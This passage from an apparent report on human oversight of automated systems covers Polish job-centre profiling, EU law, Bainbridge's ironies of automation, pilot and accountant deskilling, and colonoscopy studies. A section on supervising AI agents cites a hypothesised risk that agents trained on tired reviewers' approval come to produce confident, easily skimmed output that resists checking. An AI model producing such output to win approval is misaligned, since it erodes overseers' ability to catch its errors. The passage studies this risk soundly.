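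The second agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence and a computer sent out a fixed fine. The prosecutor could no longer reduce it for a missing sign, because the law had changed along with the technology. Officials therefore lost discretion because of the law as well as the software.

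Students whose grants no longer depended on an official's view of sewing probably gained from the change. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies that found decisions followed the law much better when expert systems fully supported them. They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing.

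### Discretion that survives

Other researchers have found that frontline staff keep a good deal of discretion after a program is introduced, and sometimes gain new kinds. In a small study of children's services, Snow (2020) found that more than a third of practitioners ignored the algorithmic tool they were supposed to use, and that deference to it was very uncommon. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors.

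That could be a sound objection or a convenient excuse. Snow also found that bias persisted among the practitioners, so people who still use their judgement don't necessarily use it well.

Staff can also influence a program through the information they give it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes American child-welfare caseworkers who had to use an algorithm that assessed children's mental health needs. Its scores also affected foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the pay. This may have helped the children they worked with, but the agency could no longer rely on the scores as a record of children's needs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) adds that when algorithms disrupt normal procedures, caseworkers have to do repair work without extra time or resources.

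The two readings are compatible, because a program can prevent staff from making open exceptions while leaving them free to choose what to type.

### Three profiles for the unemployed

Poland's job centres show both effects. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. The software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a counsellor interviewed the person to answer the other sixteen. The counsellor could then change the profile.

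Counsellors seldom changed a profile. Early ministry figures reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) show that about half of the counsellors had done so at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. Later research in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) put the rate still below 4 per cent.

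One reason was that disagreeing took more work than agreeing. Counsellors could accept a profile without writing anything, but to change one they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In Allegheny County, call workers faced a similar burden because they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" case. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* describes the general pattern, in which whoever departs from the machine's recommendation has to justify doing so. Making people explain an override can deter careless ones, but it also deters good ones unless following the machine requires some explanation too.

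Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. According to ministry figures for that December, an interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions at all. If a justification took five minutes to write, changing a profile would have doubled the time needed for a case.

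The program also gave counsellors only 22 fixed answers to the question of what made it difficult for someone to take up work. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people often mentioned both. If a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, one counsellor entered "too much competition", because employers didn't want to hire people without one. Anyone who later read the file would find a plausible reason but no sign that the person was homeless.

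The unemployed person could not correct the answer either. The ministry suspected unemployed people of lying to get better help, so it advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the list of replies from them. They also could not appeal against the profile. Letting them read the screen would have provided a free check on the data.

Finally, performance targets influenced counsellors' decisions after profiling. Job centres that scored well on efficiency received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Counsellors therefore had a reason to give scarce programme places to people who were likely to find work anyway.

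Some counsellors decided in advance which profile a person should have and chose answers that would produce it. At least one made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. Counsellors who do this have no need to override the program, so the low override rate does not prove that counsellors obeyed it. This kind of discretion is worse than an open override in one respect, because it leaves no record that a manager or a court could examine.

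The rate also doesn't show how much each feature mattered. Testing that would have required removing the green warning in some offices and giving counsellors more time in others. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish counsellors' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and points out that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits. Training counsellors to resist automation bias would not have given them more time or a better list of answers.

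The ministry had also made the most important choice, how many people would fall into each profile, before any interviews. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but internal documents show that officials had tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent, which affected hundreds of thousands of people. This supports Bovens and Zouridis's view that discretion moves away from the front line, except that in Poland it went mainly to the ministry, not to programmers.

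In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of Poland's local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018, holding that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use. The government abolished it the following year.

### What the screen shows first

A system's designers also choose when the supervisor sees the machine's advice. In the MASAI trial, for instance, radiologists were told to read each mammogram before they switched on the program's marks.

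An office could apply the same idea to claims by hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. This would take more time on every claim, and in Everett's trial with GPT-4, physicians did no better when they gave their own analysis first. But the office would have a record of what its caseworkers decided before they saw the recommendation, which an "accept" button alone can't provide.

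### Warehouses and delivery rounds

In industry, the people who lose discretion are often those a program measures. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) studies a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. For two weeks at a time, workers wore sensors that recorded how they walked, bent and lifted, and software turned the recordings into maps and charts of the work. Process engineers used these to redesign the layout, buy machines or install new shelving.

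Germany gives elected works councils a say over technology that could monitor staff, and the council in this case negotiated strong protections. Taking part was voluntary, the data were anonymous, and management could not use them to judge individuals. Before the measurements, engineers also asked workers about awkward or slow steps in the process.

Once management had the data, however, it no longer involved the workers. Engineers and local managers interpreted the charts and proposed the changes, and the company held no workshops where workers could discuss improvements. Some workers called themselves "lab rats". The engineers kept plenty of discretion. One described receiving about 500 charts for a project and having to work out from experience which mattered, because the software did not recommend anything.

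As in the Dutch grants agency, judgement moved from the people who did the work to the specialists who designed it. Toyota tried to do the opposite with its manual lines, where improvements came from the workers' experience of the job. Krzywdzinski and colleagues studied only one company, so they can't say how common this is. But they also interviewed managers at the software supplier and could not identify any customer that used the technology to give workers more influence.

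*Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024), a study by the European Commission's research centre and the International Labour Organization, presents case studies from logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, India and South Africa. The technologies in logistics included picking robots, hand-held scanners and programs that plan postal workers' routes. Rani and colleagues found that logistics workers had less discretion than before, although human decisions remained prominent. The effects on job quality in Italy and France are uncertain, partly because supervisors were present during the interviews, which may have discouraged workers from complaining.

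The technology's effects also varied by country. Workers in South Africa faced closer surveillance and some punishments, while regulation in Italy and France seemed to be preventing the worst of this. Workers at one Italian company said the technology had made their job safer and less tiring. In all four countries, trade unions generally had little involvement in decisions about the technology.

### What European law requires

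European Union law now regulates some of these design choices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general, while the AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | organisations that decide about people | no significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | May 2018 |
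| AI Act, Article 14 | developers of high-risk AI | a design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | organisations that use high-risk AI | supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

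In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome, and not only on whether a person formally makes the final decision. The court didn't specify how strong this reliance must be. A bank may follow 99 per cent of scores because it defers to them or because the scores are good.

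The two AI Act articles did not yet apply in December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they were due to take effect for many systems that August, but an amendment postponed them shortly beforehand. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards that translate the requirements into everyday procedures.

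Lawyers disagree about whether the Act demands too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case and no share of errors that a supervisor must catch. A Polish counsellor with twenty seconds per question might have had the training and formal authority that Article 26 requires, but hardly had the support it also requires.

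The AI Act might not have covered her. Its definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, and some of the worst systems in public administration have been that simple. The Polish formula was probably such a program, and so was the income averaging in Robodebt.

### False security and misplaced blame

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm even where they apply. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising a bad recommendation. The second flaw follows from the first. A government can justify using an otherwise unacceptable tool by promising that an official will check every decision, but the tool's faults remain. The agency and the company that sold the tool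 can then avoid responsibility for the damage.

Green's first point is too strong as a general rule, because Allegheny's call workers often made up for scores that were too low. The second depends on what the agency would have done without the promise of oversight. If it would have used the tool anyway, a weak check is no worse than none. But if the promise persuaded legislators to approve the tool, the weak check helped cause the harm.

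The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Arizona partly fits this description. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers attentive, a problem the company could have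 foreseen and the driver could not have fixed.

A Polish counsellor was in a similar position, with less at stake. Her name and reasons went on record if she changed a profile, but the ministry could still point out that the final decision had been hers if she accepted a wrong one.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

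Others try to specify what a supervisor needs, so that an inspector could check whether an arrangement provides it. Wagner et al. (2025) ask which options the person can choose from, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and how much accountability and liability she bears. The EDPS adds that she needs expertise. The Polish system would have done badly on the first three questions. An inspector could have established this from the list of answers and the interview times before anyone was harmed.

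Even in good working conditions, a supervisor may miss errors, but an organisation can test for this directly. Airport security does so with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. A benefits office could mix 100 recommendations known to be wrong into a month's claims and count how many its caseworkers correct. It would also have to count how many good recommendations they reject, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything. The result would be more informative than an override rate, since a low rate can mean either that caseworkers agree with good advice or that they have stopped reading it. But managers can only plant errors that they recognise as errors. In Michigan, the agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, so a caseworker who doubted this would have failed such a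 test.

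## Why does supervising a machine wear away the knowledge that supervision needs?

People who supervise a machine get less practice at the task than people who do it, and often have less contact with its subject matter. A benefits office could therefore give its caseworkers enough time, real authority and a well-designed screen, and still find ten years later that few of them can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem mainly in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

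### Bainbridge's argument

Her argument has three premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to people.
2. Those other tasks, especially taking over when something goes wrong, need more skill than routine work.
3. People kept that skill by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

If all three are true, automation raises the level of skill an operator needs and takes away the practice that maintained it.

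Designers may see the operator as unreliable and want to remove him, but there are always tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them. He may also have to deal with the designers' mistakes.

When an experienced operator raises the temperature in a plant by hand, he makes a few adjustments and it moves smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may have become a novice. If the temperature swings after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is still faulty or he has turned a valve too far. He also needs more skill than on an average day, because he usually takes over when the plant is already running abnormally.

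Bainbridge gives two reasons for the third premise. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace this experience. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Norsk Hydro's retired workers belonged to such an earlier generation.

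The third premise is also the easiest to challenge, because routine work exercises only some of the skills that an emergency requires. A pilot who lands by hand every day keeps his feel for the controls but may never see a blocked airspeed sensor in his career. A simulator can show him one at any time. Bainbridge also recommends simulators, but points out that they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her argument is therefore most convincing where routine work and emergencies require the same skills. It matters least where a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, and she says such plants should do so automatically.

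One consequence is awkward for managers. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the most spending on training.

### Four different losses

An operator who fails to deal with an emergency may have lost any of four things, and people often call all of them deskilling.

The operator may have stopped paying attention. According to studies that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can signal abnormal readings, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

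A supervisor may be alert but have lost track of the situation. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over within seconds can't do that. Automation can also hide a growing fault. If a tank leaks and the controller pumps in more liquid to compensate, the level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit.

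Supervisors may understand a situation but have lost the skill to deal with it because they no longer practise it. Or they may have lost contact with the process and the people who work on it, and so no longer renew their tacit knowledge.

| Loss | When it sets in | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention lapses | within about half an hour | a break or an alarm |
| The operator loses track of the situation | when he stops following the process | time to check and think |
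| A practised skill decays | over months or years | practice |
| Contact with the process or its people ends | over years, or between generations | working on the process again, beside people who know it |

Inattention and lost skill need different remedies, because an alarm will wake an operator without teaching him what to do, and a refresher course won't keep him awake on a night shift.

Bainbridge also described a difficulty that would remain even if operators kept all their knowledge. A company may install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster. The operator then can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it didn't think human judgement was good enough.

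### From the mill floor to the control room

Papermakers traditionally judged their work partly by feeling how moist the paper was and hearing when a machine was running badly. When mills computerised in the 1980s, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms, where they watched symbols on screens. Zuboff described this change in her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. She studied three paper mills, as well as offices and a pharmaceutical company, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor.

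*I wouldn't bank on IT*, a more critical review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" among pulp mill workers. They weren't sure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button did. One engineer said an operator who saw a dash on the screen had to be able to relate it to a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. Operators used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk.

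These operators could at least picture the room, because they had stood in it. Someone who starts in the control room can learn how the dash normally behaves, and may get better at the job every year, but has no memory of the pulp to compare it with. If a sensor sticks, an operator who has worked beside the pulp might realise that the reading makes no physical sense. Losing contact with the material is different from losing a practised skill, because more practice at the screen won't give the newcomer that knowledge.

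Some of what the mill workers lost may not have been worth keeping. A moisture sensor can be more accurate than a thumb, in which case the mill needs workers to judge moisture by touch only when the sensor fails. Zuboff didn't think computers had to leave workers ignorant. She used the word "informate" for technology that gives people new information about their work, from which they can learn to understand it differently.

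### What pilots forget

Flight simulators record how far an aircraft strays from its intended path, so researchers can measure pilots' skills more precisely than those of mill workers.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew with full automation, then without the autopilot but with a display that showed them how to steer, and then without either. The researchers counted only errors large enough to matter in practice, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

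The pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival phase, they went off course in only 1 of 48 attempts without either aid, and none of the differences between the three conditions was statistically significant. Yet only two of them said they ever practised flying this way.

Pilots had far more trouble without the computer that plans and tracks the route, because they had to work out for themselves where they were and what came next. In separate tests, Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments give wrong readings.

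| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 |

All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the airspeed, but half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. They also all noticed when one altimeter failed, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

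About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills if they let their thoughts drift instead of actively following what the automation does. But the pilots whose minds wandered may have made more mistakes simply because they weren't concentrating that day. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and since it tested each pilot only once, it can't show that anyone's skills had declined.

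An experiment reported by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971 gives some support to the idea that knowledge decays without use. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots continue to supervise the automation.

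In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured smaller errors in a much larger group. They had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline each fly an approach by hand, without the steering display, in gusty wind and low cloud. The averages in the table come from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same pilots.

| Group | Total flying hours | Landings in the previous 30 days |
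|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total experience or years since flight school did. An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the licensing limits on a manual approach, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The two studies probably include some of the same pilots, so neither independently confirms the other.

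The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the much heavier A340, which may explain part of the difference, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Both aircraft are highly automated, so the comparison is between pilots who land often and pilots who seldom do. It shows that precise flying needs recent practice. It doesn't show that automation alone wears the skill away, because long-haul pilots would land only a few times a month even if they flew the whole journey by hand.

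Casner's 747 pilots seem to contradict this, because they still flew well by hand with little practice. But a pilot can become less precise without going 300 feet off altitude. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, who may be unusually good at flying tests. Together, the studies suggest that without practice, pilots get somewhat worse at hand-flying and are more likely to lose the thinking skills that go with it. Regulators' rules on recent practice, which a later section covers, partly reflect this difference.

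### An accounting firm without its software

A company that keeps its software running may never find out what its staff can do without the software. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe that found out by accident. The firm, which they call AccComp, had almost 1,000 employees.

Some of its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. This is harder than it sounds because a company's accounts and its tax return follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a €10,000 machine. Its accounts might spread the cost over ten years, at €1,000 a year, while the tax rules might let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year, starting with €2,500. An accountant has to record the €1,500 difference, carry it forward, and do the same for the client's other fixed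 assets.

In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did all this and produced finished tax reports. Seven years later, managers who wanted a simpler set of IT systems replaced it with general accounting software that had no such function. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences, because the accountants hadn't fully realised that the old program had been recording them. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's maker. The one employee responsible for keeping up the team's expertise had left soon after the decision to drop the program.

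In interviews, the accountants described gradually withdrawing from the work. The program could display explanations of its calculations, but they rarely read them. One recalled tuning out during training sessions because the rules were already built into the program. Another had copied its suggested answers straight into replies to the tax agency. They also had much less contact with the agency, because the program's reports contained few errors to discuss. The accountants therefore lost practice as well as conversations that may have helped them learn how officials interpreted the law.

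Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two feedback loops. In the first, an accountant with a burdensome task can either get better at it, which takes a long time, or leave it to the program, which helps at once. The program works so well that she stops paying attention, and her skill fades. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder, so she has more reason to rely on the program. In the second loop, the program improves the firm's results, so her managers see no need to insist on training, and she practises even less.

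Neither loop gives any warning of the loss while the program keeps working. Reliable software makes the problem worse, because accountants would have kept checking a program that often made mistakes. The program's explanations also weakened the habit of checking, since staff felt they could look things up if they needed to.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built this model to fit one firm, mostly from people's memories, and nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. Two of them had joined at about that time and never learned the finer points, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), cites studies in which business software left skills intact or replaced them with new ones. One possible reason is that people keep learning if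 the software gives them other mental work.

The accountants also recovered. They worked through old cases, studied the law, asked colleagues in other departments and attended newly compulsory training, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The accounting manager still considers the automated software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024).

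The accountants were legally responsible for reports they no longer understood, and a firm in that position depends heavily on its supplier. A defender of full automation could reasonably say that the firm's mistake was to remove a program that worked, but the firm may have to do without the program anyway if the supplier doubles its price or goes bankrupt.

### When everybody follows the same advice

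Supervisors can also lose knowledge as a group without any of them noticing the loss individually. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI doesn't. In their experiments, people with AI advice gave more accurate answers, but their answers became more alike and reflected less of this knowledge. In simulations based on the results, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

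A group's decisions can get worse even when each member's judgement improves. In an invented example, nine caseworkers each judge a claim correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of the nine is then right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all start following a program that is right 80 per cent of the time, each caseworker improves by ten percentage points, but the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

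The people in the experiments had given up answers of their own in favour of the AI's. They probably hadn't forgotten anything, so practising the task wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving each person personalised advice, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and groups. The loss matters less in an office where only one caseworker sees each claim, because the decision isn't put to a vote. But if all the caseworkers adopt the program's view of a certain kind of claim, a colleague who would have objected may no longer do so.

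### Supervising AI agents

Bainbridge's operators had too little to do, but people who supervise AI agents often have too much. These agents are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction. An agent may edit files, run other programs and revise its plans faster than anybody can read about it, and it may stop repeatedly to ask for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work damages the abilities it requires.

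People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely and adopt shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code must be correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose, over a longer period, the expertise they need to spot mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it.

One position paper raises a possibility that Bainbridge didn't consider, that the machine may change in response to its weakened supervisor. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of it, which would make careful checking harder still. The paper presents this loop as a risk and has no data showing that it has happened.

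Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the reader to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise while the work is under way. That is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Much of the evidence the paper cites on agents also concerns fatigue and inattention, which breaks or a better division of work might cure. To show that supervisors are losing skill, researchers would have to test how well supervisors work without the machine before and after they start using it, as a colonoscopy study in the next section tried to do.

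## How strong is the evidence that professionals lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' work without this software before and after they had become used to having it.

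### Four Polish centres

Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It was active on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues analysed the examinations done without AI from about three months before the introduction to three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting to know the software. This left 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

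The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In examinations done without AI, this rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

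On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI appears to have helped only when this rate is compared with the 22.4 per cent they found without it in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in colonoscopy, because using it on some days made the doctors worse on the others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

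The figure for AI days also raises a doubt about the Polish study itself. Detection fell on both kinds of day, but less on days when the software helped, which is what would have happened if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

### What else changed that winter

The two periods involved different patients. The later ones were somewhat younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), and more of them were men (45 per cent, up from 38). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes have opposite effects on how many adenomas there are to find, and adjusting for them barely altered the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in those reasons.

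Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI.

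Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the tube out. Doctors who hurried in the second period could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. It isn't clear that they hurried, because the end of screening may have offset the extra patients.

Other measures were less worrying. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the fall was not statistically significant. The average for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think this is hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill.

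That objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, though one of the two declines was not statistically significant. Cancers and large growths are also easier to see than small ones, as UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* points out, so a doctor who had become worse at finding small adenomas might still find the larger ones and the cancers. The stable figures are better evidence that patients came to little immediate harm than that the doctors' performance hadn't changed.

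On average, each doctor did only about 42 examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and 34 in the three months after. In an article on The Hospitalist's website, the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate could vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in so small a sample. Chance is less likely to explain the fall across all 19 doctors, but it may explain whose rates fell furthest. Rates at the two centres with the highest starting figures fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0, while those at the other two fell from 22.9 to 19.0 and from 21.7 to 20.9. The UCSF commentary concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could account for the pattern.

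The study had no comparison group of similar centres that worked without AI over the same winter. Including one would have resolved most of these objections.

### Less skill or less effort?

Even if AI did cause the fall in detection rates, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have come to rely on the AI's boxes and search less thoroughly when none appear, while still recognising any adenoma they look at. Detection rates would fall in the same way if doctors searched as carefully as ever but could no longer recognise a flat adenoma in the middle of the screen.

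Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is closer to the first case. They suppose that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Bhuta also thinks the software could only affect doctors by getting them used to paying less attention, as may happen to drivers of partly self-driving cars.

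Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish results more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can trust software to spot growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding how to treat a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skill it needs for when the software fails or gives misleading results. This interpretation is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else.

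A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma is no better off if the cause was inattention rather than lost skill. But the distinction matters to the hospital, because the two problems need different remedies.

To separate lost skill from reduced effort, researchers could randomly assign doctors, not days, to work with or without AI for six months, and then take the software away from everyone. They would measure detection and withdrawal time in ordinary work, and also show the doctors recordings that contain known adenomas, telling them it was a test so that everybody tried hard. If the doctors who had used AI did worse in ordinary work but equally well on the recordings, the cause would be reduced effort. If they did worse on both, they would have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random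 order. Such a trial could establish whether AI causes a fall in performance, but it would still need something like the recordings to explain why.

The Polish researchers have become more cautious. When the paper came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the results pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply, printed after the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and said better studies were needed to determine whether the effect was genuine.

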